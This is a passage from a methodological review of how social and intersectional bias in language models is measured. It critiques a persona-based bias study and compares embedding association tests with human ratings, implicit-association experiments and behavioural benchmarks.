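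Arimanda and Muthiah used LIME to look for words that influenced an answer's score. The method masks or replaces words in the answer, recomputes the score each time and fits a simple model to estimate each word's effect. For GPT-4o the influential words included "elite" and "unpaid internship", and for LLaMA-4 "systemic barriers" and "marginalized communities". LIME can explain the encoder-based score, but not why the chat model chose those words or whether it used them to endorse a stereotype or criticise one.

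### Choosing classes by their scores

The corpus contained 20 classes, and Arimanda and Muthiah chose these six partly because they had high bias scores. This makes the reported scores larger than one would expect from six randomly chosen classes. Suppose the true score of every class were zero, and random variation gave the measured scores a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring signs, all 20 scores would average about 0.16, and the six largest would average about 0.30.

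The other 14 classes also seem to have had little data. The corpus has 160 sentences about composite identities and 100 neutral ones. If each of the six chosen classes accounts for 20 sentences, the other 14 share the remaining 40, or about three each. A study could avoid this problem by choosing its classes on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another.

The paper doesn't report separate scores for the 100 neutral sentences, which could have provided a useful baseline. The I-WEAT and I-SEAT scores for the corpus itself, 0.79 and 0.68, are larger than any of the scores for the models' answers. Part of an answer's score may therefore come from wording it repeats from the prompt.

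### Three columns that move together

Arimanda and Muthiah present CEAT, I-WEAT and I-SEAT as tests at different levels of language, so agreement between them might seem to strengthen each result. But the agreement is unusually close:

| Model and class | CEAT | I-WEAT | I-SEAT | I-SEAT / CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gender + Race + Public-Health | −0.502 | −0.494 | −0.451 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-4, Disability + Region + Education-Access | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.90 |
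| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Class + Age + Career-Wealth | −0.342 | −0.344 | −0.307 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Culture/Tradition + Age + Workplace | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.011 | 0.20 |

In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and class, I-SEAT is between 0.88 and 0.93 times CEAT. In 22 of them, it's within 0.001 of 0.9 times CEAT. CEAT and I-WEAT never differ by more than 0.01.

Three independent encoders would not normally agree this closely. Husse and Spitz got effects with opposite signs even when they used two kinds of vector from the same model. Arimanda and Muthiah say they normalised the scores but don't explain how. Dividing each column by a constant could put all three on the same scale, but it couldn't make the scores proportional if they weren't already. Using one test's scores to adjust another's could make them proportional. Until the raw scores and the code for this step are clear, it's safest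 to count the three columns as one piece of evidence.

### Adding a persona

The second task measured how much the scores changed when the model answered in character. Arimanda and Muthiah asked each model five questions, on topics such as leadership and who is suited to working in tech, once without a persona and once with each of six personas. The change is the Bias Amplification Differential (BAD):

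BAD = average over the three tests of (score with the persona − score without it)

The Persona Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the average BAD score over the five questions. With the persona of a Black woman with a disability, GPT-4o had BAD scores of −0.086, −0.129, −0.238, −0.119 and −0.104, so its PSI was −0.135. The paper proposes a measure called BADx that combines BAD, PSI, a volatility score and the LIME analysis, but the individual numbers the paper labels "BADx" are BAD scores.

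| Persona | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | LLaMA-4 | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | Gemma-3n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Black woman with a disability in corporate America | −0.135 | −0.158 | −0.037 | −0.046 | −0.086 |
| B: gay teacher in a rural school | −0.091 | −0.114 | −0.085 | −0.058 | −0.065 |
| C: elderly immigrant woman with a small business | −0.105 | −0.084 | −0.080 | −0.088 | −0.069 |
| D: unemployed middle-aged man from a poor rural background | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
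| E: conservative immigrant father | 0.163 | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| F: young male gamer | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.065 |

All 75 BAD scores for personas A to C are negative, and all 75 for D to F are positive. Arimanda and Muthiah call the first three personas marginalised and the other three structurally advantaged. They conclude that the models suppress bias for the marginalised personas and amplify it for the advantaged ones.

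That conclusion holds only if positive scores mean stereotypical answers, as in the introduction. Under the rule in the methods section, a negative BAD means that the persona made the answer more stereotypical, so all five models would stereotype more when they answered as the Black woman, the gay teacher or the elderly immigrant woman. The quoted answers fit the introduction's rule better. An answer that links leadership to assertiveness and top schools scored 0.221, while one that links it to vision and adaptability scored −0.086. But a few selected answers can't establish which rule the whole table follows, and one of them seems to have the wrong score. The paper gives 0.308 for the gamer's answer about technology, but in the results that score belongs to DeepSeek-R1's answer about leadership. No model scored above 0.112 for the gamer on the technology question.

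Even with the sign settled, the personas differ in too many ways to identify what caused the shift. D to F are all men, and A and C are women. Persona D is poor and unemployed, and E is an immigrant, so calling both "advantaged" is debatable. Some personas also have stated opinions, such as the gay teacher who advocates inclusion and the immigrant father who criticises modern education, and a model that plays these roles well should write different answers. Changing one attribute at a time would show whether gender, social status or opinions produced the shift.

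The answers without a persona aren't neutral either. Tan and Lee found that naming an identity usually changed answers least when the people in the scenario were middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born or white. A persona close to what a model assumes by default could therefore get a small BAD score even if the default answer is stereotyped.

Because BAD scores keep their signs, a persona that raised one answer's score by 0.2 and lowered another's by 0.2 would have a sensitivity index of zero. This didn't happen here because the signs never varied within a persona, but averaging the absolute changes would measure sensitivity better.

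Volatility should measure how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. But for four of the five models, the reported values match the standard deviation of the BAD scores over the five questions, to within 0.001. For example, GPT-4o's five scores for persona A have a standard deviation of 0.053, the same as the volatility in the paper. DeepSeek-R1's high volatility of 0.109 for the same persona therefore shows that its scores varied from question to question, not that its answers varied when a question was repeated.

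Arimanda and Muthiah describe the study as a controlled proof of concept and interpret the findings as relative patterns in this corpus, not as estimates of how common bias is. They note that the corpus is small and only in English, and that they haven't yet checked BADx against human judgements of bias. These limits are sensible, but the sign problem affects relative patterns too, because reversing the sign reverses the order of the models. The evidence is also too weak to support their claim that GPT-4o's persona-driven swings increase deployment risk.

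### A design that could support a claim about the text

A researcher who wants to know whether a chat model writes less favourably about elderly rural women than about young urban men should use prompts that differ only in the identity, such as "Describe a day in the life of an elderly rural woman." Testing for an interaction would also need prompts that change age, region and gender separately. The researcher should fix the word lists and the meaning of a positive score before the model writes anything, and make them public. The model version and generation settings should also be fixed in advance and made public, since *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) warns that different experimental settings can drastically change the conclusions.

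The next step is to separate the encoder's reaction to the identity words from differences in the rest of the text. The researcher can swap the identity words and pronouns in each finished answer and score it again. With invented scores for pleasantness:

| Answer originally written about | Scored with words for young urban men | Scored with words for elderly rural women |
|---|---|---|
| Young urban men | 0.05 | −0.07 |
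| Elderly rural women | 0.01 | −0.10 |

The original answers' scores differ by −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15. Changing only the identity words lowers the score by 0.12 in the first row and 0.11 in the second, an average of 0.115. Changing only the rest of the text lowers it by 0.04 in the first column and 0.03 in the second, an average of 0.035. The two averages add up to the full gap, so in this example about three-quarters of the apparent bias comes from the encoder, and only the remaining 0.035 is evidence about how the chat model wrote.

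Some answers won't make sense after their identity words are swapped, such as one about a grandmother's pregnancy. The researcher could instead delete the identity words from both answers, as *What is in a name?* removes names before embedding a text. That study used chat models for the deletions, but a fixed list of replacements is safer for a bias test because a chat model might change other words too.

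Comparing two chat models on the same prompts also helps, because the identity words' effect on the encoder's embeddings should largely cancel out if both models use those words similarly. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) takes a related approach for models whose internal vectors are accessible, measuring bias as a shift from a reference model. These comparisons can show that one model is more biased than another, but not that either is unbiased.

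The researcher should repeat the whole analysis with several encoders, preferably from different families. Each encoder should first pass a control test on whole texts, such as scoring descriptions of a pleasant holiday above descriptions of a miserable one. Cosine scales differ between encoders, so the researcher should compare the direction of the text effect and its size relative to the control, not the raw scores.

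The statistics should treat the prompts as the independent units. Twenty prompts with five answers each and ten sentences per answer produce 1,000 sentences but only 20 independent units. Yadav gives an extreme example of treating dependent data as independent. Comparing every man's biography with every woman's produced up to 290 million pairs within one profession. A standard test on these pairs gave a p-value of almost zero for a difference of 0.0046. Yadav's corrected test uses one score for each of the 28 professions.

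For chat models, the researcher can compute one text effect per prompt and test whether the average differs from zero. If the effects had a standard deviation of 0.1 over 20 prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.047, too wide to distinguish the −0.035 in the example from zero. With 100 prompts, it would be about ±0.02.

Researchers can also check generated text without an encoder. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people from various composite groups and looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of each group than in descriptions of default groups such as white people and men. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. This method identifies the words behind a difference, so a researcher can read them in context and see whether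 the model is repeating a stereotype or criticising it.

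## Checking the scores against people and model behaviour

The simplest way to check a score is to run a different embedding test on the same model. If the two tests give opposite results for Black women, at least one is misleading. Researchers can also compare the scores with stereotypes that people report, or with the model's behaviour in use.

### Agreement between tests

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz ran eight tests on five models, using SEAT with sentence vectors, SEAT with word vectors, and CEAT. Two of the eight tests compare white men with Black women. For each model, the table shows how closely one method's eight scores correlate with another's.

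| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence SEAT and word SEAT | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Sentence SEAT and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Word SEAT and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

With only eight scores per method, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and seven of the 15 do.

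In BERT, the composite tests cause most of the disagreement between methods. Without them, the correlation in the published scores rises from −0.44 to 0.43 between the two versions of SEAT, and from 0.02 to 0.68 between sentence SEAT and CEAT. Six scores are very few, but the methods seem to agree reasonably well about BERT except on the tests that concern Black women.

Husse and Spitz also tried the log probability bias score (LPBS), which puts a group word and a trait word in the same sentence and uses the probabilities BERT gives to hidden words instead of cosines. Its correlations with the three cosine methods were 0.23, −0.14 and −0.12. On the broader of the two composite tests, LPBS gave BERT a score of 0.36, while the cosine methods gave scores from −0.53 to 1.49.

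LPBS can't show which of the others is right. With the full word lists, it scored only 0.09 on the flower-insect control. It also fails on rare words, because their probabilities can be too small for the computer to represent, and many Black women's names are rare.

Even close agreement wouldn't prove the cosine methods are accurate. They use the same names and model, so an odd vector for one name could distort all of them.

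### Agreement with people's judgements

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, collected human ratings to compare with the scores. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate social groups on 16 pairs of opposed traits, such as powerless–powerful and cold–warm. They were asked how American society views each group, because people may hide their own prejudices. Of 247 participants, 133 passed the quality checks, which left 20 sets of ratings for each of 25 groups.

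Cao and colleagues then scored the same groups and traits in BERT and RoBERTa with three kinds of measure:

- **CEAT**, adapted to score one group at a time.
- **ILPS**, which measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a trait in a sentence such as "Asians are [blank]". A corrected version handles traits that the tokenizer splits into pieces.
- **The sensitivity test (SeT)**, which measures how much the model's last layer would have to change before the trait became its top prediction. A smaller change means a stronger association.

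The table gives Kendall's τ, which compares how people and the model rank the associations. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CEAT | 0.019 | 0.111 |
| ILPS | 0.169 | 0.094 |
| ILPS, corrected | 0.175 | 0.015 |
| SeT | 0.199 | 0.116 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.199 means that the model's ordering matches people's for about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for CEAT on RoBERTa is 51%, but on BERT, CEAT does almost as well as SeT.

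The comparison may be a little unfair to CEAT. Cao and colleagues chose the sentence templates for the other measures by how well the results matched ratings of four of the 25 groups, but CEAT has no templates to tune. They also used only one adjective for each end of a trait. If each draw used one vector per adjective, the adapted effect size would always be at its positive or negative limit, showing only which adjective was closer. Averaging many draws would recover some of the lost information.

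Cao and colleagues applied SeT to RoBERTa using phrases for composite groups, such as "Catholic teenager". On average, a pair's trait scores had a correlation of 0.56 with those of the more similar of its two identities. The combination itself may explain some of the remaining variation, but some is due to wording. Scores for phrases in the reverse order, such as "teenage Catholic person", had a correlation of only 0.69 with those for the original phrases. Age and political party tended to affect a pair's scores more than the other identity did, while race and nationality tended to affect them less.

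The study counted a trait as emergent if the pair scored higher on it than both components did. Rahul and colleagues found this criterion unreliable for detecting interactions, and some of its results look odd. For example, almost every nationality combined with "mechanic" came out as trustworthy and likeable, which probably reflects the word "mechanic" more than national stereotypes.

The study had no human ratings of the composite groups, so Cao and colleagues checked the race-by-gender results against Ghavami and Peplau's student survey. Of the associations the method flagged, 83% were correct, and it found 65% of all the correct ones. Random guessing would score 72% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The 72% figure implies that 72% of all candidates are correct, so flagging every candidate would find all the correct ones with only slightly lower precision. The published figures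 also imply that the method wrongly flagged about a third of the incorrect candidates. Cao and colleagues conclude that the model is not particularly good at identifying emergent stereotypes.

### How people respond to several identities at once

Besides reported stereotypes, another human benchmark is the kind of reaction-time test on which WEAT is based. *Intersectional Implicit Bias* (Connor, Weeks and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 5,204 participants, mostly using photographs of people who varied in race, gender, social class and age. Participants pressed keys to sort words as "good" or "bad" and photographs as "person". In some rounds "person" shared a key with "good", and in others it shared a key with "bad". The researchers could then calculate a score for each photograph from the whole sample's response times.

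Gender had the largest and most consistent effect, in favour of women. A smaller effect favoured people who looked upper-class. Race had less consistent effects, age had none, and no interaction appeared consistently. In one study of 371 students, class mattered for photographs of women but hardly at all for photographs of men. Researchers who ran only that study could easily have reported the interaction as a general finding.

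The same 371 students also took an ordinary race IAT and showed a clear preference for White people (a conventional effect size of 0.75). Yet they showed little sign of bias against Black people when they sorted the varied photographs as "person". The race IAT labels its categories "White American" and "Black American", so participants have to attend to race. Connor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people evaluated White men more positively than Black women when race was salient, and the reverse when gender was salient.

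Like the race IAT, a WEAT race test fixes race as the dimension in advance, through its word lists. A match between the two shows that the vectors contain a racial association, but not that race would dominate when a model processes a description of an elderly, working-class Black woman. The human data also give no single correct answer for a test that compares white men with Black women.

The predominance of gender fits the static-vector results, in which women's names score as more pleasant than men's. RoBERTa's strong response to age has no counterpart in the photograph results, although Cao and colleagues measured 16 traits and Connor and colleagues mainly measured good against bad. The photographs also have confounds. In one study, researchers digitally moved faces between bodies to separate race from class, but raters found the upper-class bodies much more attractive (54 against 31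 out of 100).

### From associations to decisions

A stereotyped vector matters more if it leads to stereotyped behaviour. Early studies checked this with coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a 2021 study in which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained coreference systems on different word embeddings and tested them on sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Changing "he" to "she" makes the sentence go against the stereotype. A system's bias is its performance on the stereotypical sentences minus its performance on the changed ones.

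Bai and colleagues report that earlier research found little correlation between embedding scores and model behaviour, and suggest that mismatched tests hid the relationship. For example, a WEAT score for women's first names and family words might not predict whether a system links "he" to "physician".

To avoid this problem, Bai and colleagues designed an association test and a decision test with matching content. The association test gives a chat model a shuffled list of words and two group labels, and tells it to write one label after each word. The score is

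bias = share of group a's labels on words stereotyped as a + share of group b's labels on words stereotyped as b − 1

and runs from −1 to 1. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which gives the maximum of 1.

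Across eight models, the association test found biases for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet when questions in BBQ, a benchmark about social groups, didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 had correctly said so 98% of the time. The association test is more sensitive partly because it doesn't allow that answer. A model with a very slight preference could apply it to every word and get the maximum score of 1, so that score doesn't mean the association is strong.

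Bai and colleagues compared these results with embedding scores. They couldn't access GPT-4's vectors, so they used two of OpenAI's embedding models. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. The measures therefore rank topics fairly similarly but often differ on a particular prompt. With an open Llama 3 model, which could provide both measures, they again agreed only after averaging. Vectors from the middle layers matched the written answers best, which is another reason not to use the top layer by default.

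In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them different roles. For example, it decides whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings, with the other leading one on management. Each one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability would be 73% at a score of 1. Embedding scores also predicted decisions, but less well.

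These figures probably overstate how well the association test would predict decisions elsewhere. GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list was already in the text when it made the decision, and it may have kept its decision consistent with the list. The decisions also reused the test's subject matter, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when they concerned one person at a time. It answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying the humanities 100%.

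The study also doesn't measure whether identities interact, because each prompt includes only two labels. Another version could include labels for white men, white women, Black men and Black women in the same prompt, and compare how often the model selects each label with the rate predicted by adding the separate effects of race and gender.

### What the implicit tests measure

Psychologists disagree about what the human IAT measures, and the same disagreement applies to models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, contrast the traditional view that IAT scores reflect unconscious personal attitudes with the view that they reflect statistical learning. On the second view, people learn associations between things they repeatedly encounter together, regardless of their own beliefs.

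If the statistical view is right, it's no surprise that WEAT reproduces IAT results, because GloVe also learns from what occurs together. The match would support using embeddings as a record of associations in a culture's texts, but it would not show that a model will discriminate, just as an IAT score alone doesn't show that a person will.

Apsel and Jones tested whether written reasoning changes the associations. They ran the word-association test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without a reasoning step before the answer.

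| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is more convincing than the GPT one, since GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude result also shows a limit of embedding tests. The reasoning comes after the prompt, so turning it on should barely change the vectors for the words in the prompt, and a single association score computed from those vectors can't predict both 0.59 and 0.18.

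A second experiment used words with no social meaning, such as "provide", which tends to appear near positive words, and "cause", which tends to appear near negative ones. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning draws on the social values that developers train into some models, rather than suppressing learned associations in general. They warn that the lower scores may apply only to this task.

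Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, used a task closer to the original IAT. For a career word, the model might have to choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The correct answer is the pairing that contains "Career". In other rounds, the pairings are "Female + Career" and "Male + Family". If a model makes more mistakes in those rounds, the gender stereotype is interfering with the task. They first checked whether the model gave a valid answer, so that a refusal didn't count as a mistake.

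| Model | Career and family | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

The numbers are the estimated drops in accuracy when the pairings go against the stereotype. Claude's drops and Gemini's drop for career and family are distinguishable from zero. There were only 80 trials in each condition, so Claude's largest drop amounts to about seven fewer words sorted correctly. Sorting "salary" under "Career" is also very easy for a current model, so GPT-5 may have performed almost perfectly because the task can't reveal interference, not because the association is missing.

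Results for one dimension of bias can also depend on the kind of test. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the BBQ questions and the word-association test in five languages. Age showed the least bias on BBQ and the most on word association. The study used only 100 BBQ questions per dimension and relied on machine translation, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

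### Composite identities in model behaviour

Behavioural tests can include composite groups without a vector for each one. *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) measured the sentiment of text generated about combinations of gender, disability and religion. Scores for single identities partly explained those for combinations, with some exceptions. The topics of the text changed as well as its tone.

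Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) extended the pronoun test in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities in Coreference Resolution*. Their benchmark, WinoIdentity, adds 25 demographic markers for attributes such as age, nationality and body type to sentences about men and women, giving 245,700 prompts. It measures how confident a model is in its answer for each group, rather than only counting right and wrong answers.

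Across five models, confidence differed by as much as 40% between groups. It was lowest for doubly disadvantaged identities in sentences that went against a stereotype. A vector score can't show the harm caused when a system becomes less reliable for text about certain people. But confidence also fell when the added descriptor referred to a privileged group, so some of the effect may come from adding any unusual descriptor. The same problem makes phrases such as "non-disabled urban men" hard to test with embeddings. The lowest confidence for doubly disadvantaged groups also doesn't by itself establish an interaction.

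*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports the net bias of models' decisions for each combination of race and gender, in percentage points. The last column below is the interaction contrast, calculated from the four published figures.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.0 | −5.9 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
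| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.4 | −3.4 | −4.2 | 13.4 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | −9.3 | −10.1 | −3.7 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 9.4 | 17.0 | −3.9 | −20.3 |

Whether positive figures are favourable or unfavourable, adding the race and gender effects gives a poor prediction for Gemini and Grok, too high for one and too low for the other. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller contrasts could easily be noise. If each figure had an independent standard error of five points, each contrast would have a standard error of ten points, and only Gemini's and Grok's would be more than two standard errors from zero. Even so, the variation between models is a reason not to assume that an interaction found in BERT's vectors will appear in a current chat model.

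The choice of outcome matters too. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on BBQ and found that outcomes could be unevenly distributed across composite groups even when the usual measures of disparity were low.

### What generated stories add

All the tests so far in this section start with groups that the researcher names, so they can't detect a group that a model leaves out. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examined text generated from prompts that didn't ask for stereotypes, and used racial and gender cues in the text to infer the characters' identities. Minoritised groups were often missing, and when a story involved a difference in power, they appeared disproportionately in subordinate roles. An embedding test can show that "Latoya" is close to "servant", but not that a model rarely gives the name to a main character. However, inferring identity from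 textual cues brings back the problem of ambiguous names.

In *We Don’t Talk About That* (2024), Devinney, Björklund and Björklund closely read generated stories in Swedish and English instead of scoring them. They found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default. A reader can notice, for example, that a story mentions a character's ethnicity only when the character isn't white, which cosine scores wouldn't reveal.

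The largest of these studies is more recent. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a high income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from the finished story. To find associations, the study used a ratio called lift:

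lift(a, b) = share of characters with attribute b when the prompt specifies a / share of characters with attribute b overall

If 4% of all characters were Jewish but 10% of high-income characters were, the lift would be 2.5. The study kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated how harmful these associations were.

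Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel considered harmful. Twelve models linked Jewish characters to finance, and ten linked high incomes to Jewish characters. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations despite scoring 99.7% on BBQ, a conventional benchmark. About half of the harmful associations appeared in no more than two of a model's ten languages, and a test that uses only English names and adjectives would miss most of those.

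Lift measures how often readers would encounter a pattern, which cosine similarity can't do. Lift also has a direction, since most retired characters could be old without most old characters being retired. The cosine between "old" and "retired" is the same in either order.

However, *StereoTales* measures pairs of attributes, so it doesn't directly test composite groups. Its link between rural characters and illiteracy doesn't show whether the stereotype applies equally to young rural men and elderly rural women. Pairs can also make a stereotype about a composite group look like one about a religion. Le Jeune and colleagues report that English-language stories about Christians attracted harmful associations, apparently because the models often made those characters working-class Latin American immigrants.

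The stories contain enough information to look for such combinations, but there may be too few examples. Each model wrote 360 stories from prompts that specified a rural character, 36 in each language. If the six age categories were equally common and half the characters were women, about 30 of those stories would be about elderly rural women. A trait found in 10% of stories would appear in about three of these 30, or about six if it were twice as common. Studying that group would require prompts that specify all three attributes.

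The models' own ratings of harm had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, income, education and religion, so they would not be a substitute for the human panel. The panel has limits too, since British raters may not recognise stereotypes that are harmful in India or Brazil.

### Why researchers still use embedding tests

One reason is that embedding tests take much less computation than behavioural studies. *StereoTales* needed about 130 million words of generated text, and three models had to read all of it. A WEAT comparison of four race-by-gender groups, with 12 names per group and 50 attribute words, needs 2,400 cosines, which a laptop can compute almost instantly. A researcher can therefore check the results more thoroughly than most behavioural studies can, by changing the names, dropping each attribute word in turn and repeating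 the test thousands of times.

Embedding tests also work on models that don't write text, including the encoders that search engines use to match queries with documents by the distance between their vectors. If a job-search tool ranks applications by cosine similarity, a difference in score between two applications that are identical except for the names Latoya and Emily can change which one appears first. A test with real applications would measure that difference better than a general test with pleasant words.

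With chat models, embeddings can reveal associations that safety training hides, because they can be measured even when the model refuses to answer a question about, say, race and crime. In the study by Bai and colleagues, models declined about 20% of the decision prompts. Bai and colleagues suggest that embeddings may be better for measuring a model's internal representations, and prompts for measuring its likely behaviour. They also point out that removing every association may not be desirable, because a model that has never learned a stereotype can't recognise it in someone else's writing.

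The strongest argument for static embeddings is that researchers can trace their associations to the training text. A researcher who finds "Latoya" close to an insult in GloVe can look up the passages where the two appear together. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* estimates how a WEAT score would change if particular documents were removed from the training text. This could show whether an association with Black women's names comes from thousands of ordinary sentences or from a handful of pages. Tracing associations is much harder for a commercial chat model, because its training text is usually secret and later training can change its answers.
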